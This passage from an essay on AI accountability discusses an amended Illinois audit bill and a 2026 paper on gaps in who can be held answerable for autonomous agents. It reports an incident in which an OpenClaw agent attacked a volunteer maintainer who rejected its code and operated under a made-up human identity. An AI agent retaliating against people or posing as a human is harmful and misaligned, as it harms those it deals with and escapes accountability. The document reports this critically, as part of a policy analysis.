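The Illinois bill also gives some support to Whittaker's worry about capture. Legislators amended it to address concerns from several groups, including Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the changes dealt with auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Clearer qualifications may well improve the audits. But a company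 that helps decide what an auditor examines has an advantage, and applicants for jobs or loans had no comparable role in shaping the bill.

Some failures may be beyond the reach of any audit of a developer. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that accountability requires someone who can be questioned, judged and made to face consequences, and that some arrangements of people and software include no such person. They drew up 20 warning signs from 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out long tasks by itself. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project after the volunteer rejected its code.

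When Nguyen and colleagues say that such gaps remain "regardless of effort", they mean effort within an existing arrangement. They accept that changing the arrangement can make somebody answerable. For example, a law could require whoever runs an agent to register it under a real name. In the OpenClaw case, the agent had a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Even a perfect audit of the company whose model the agent used would not have told the volunteer whom to complain about.
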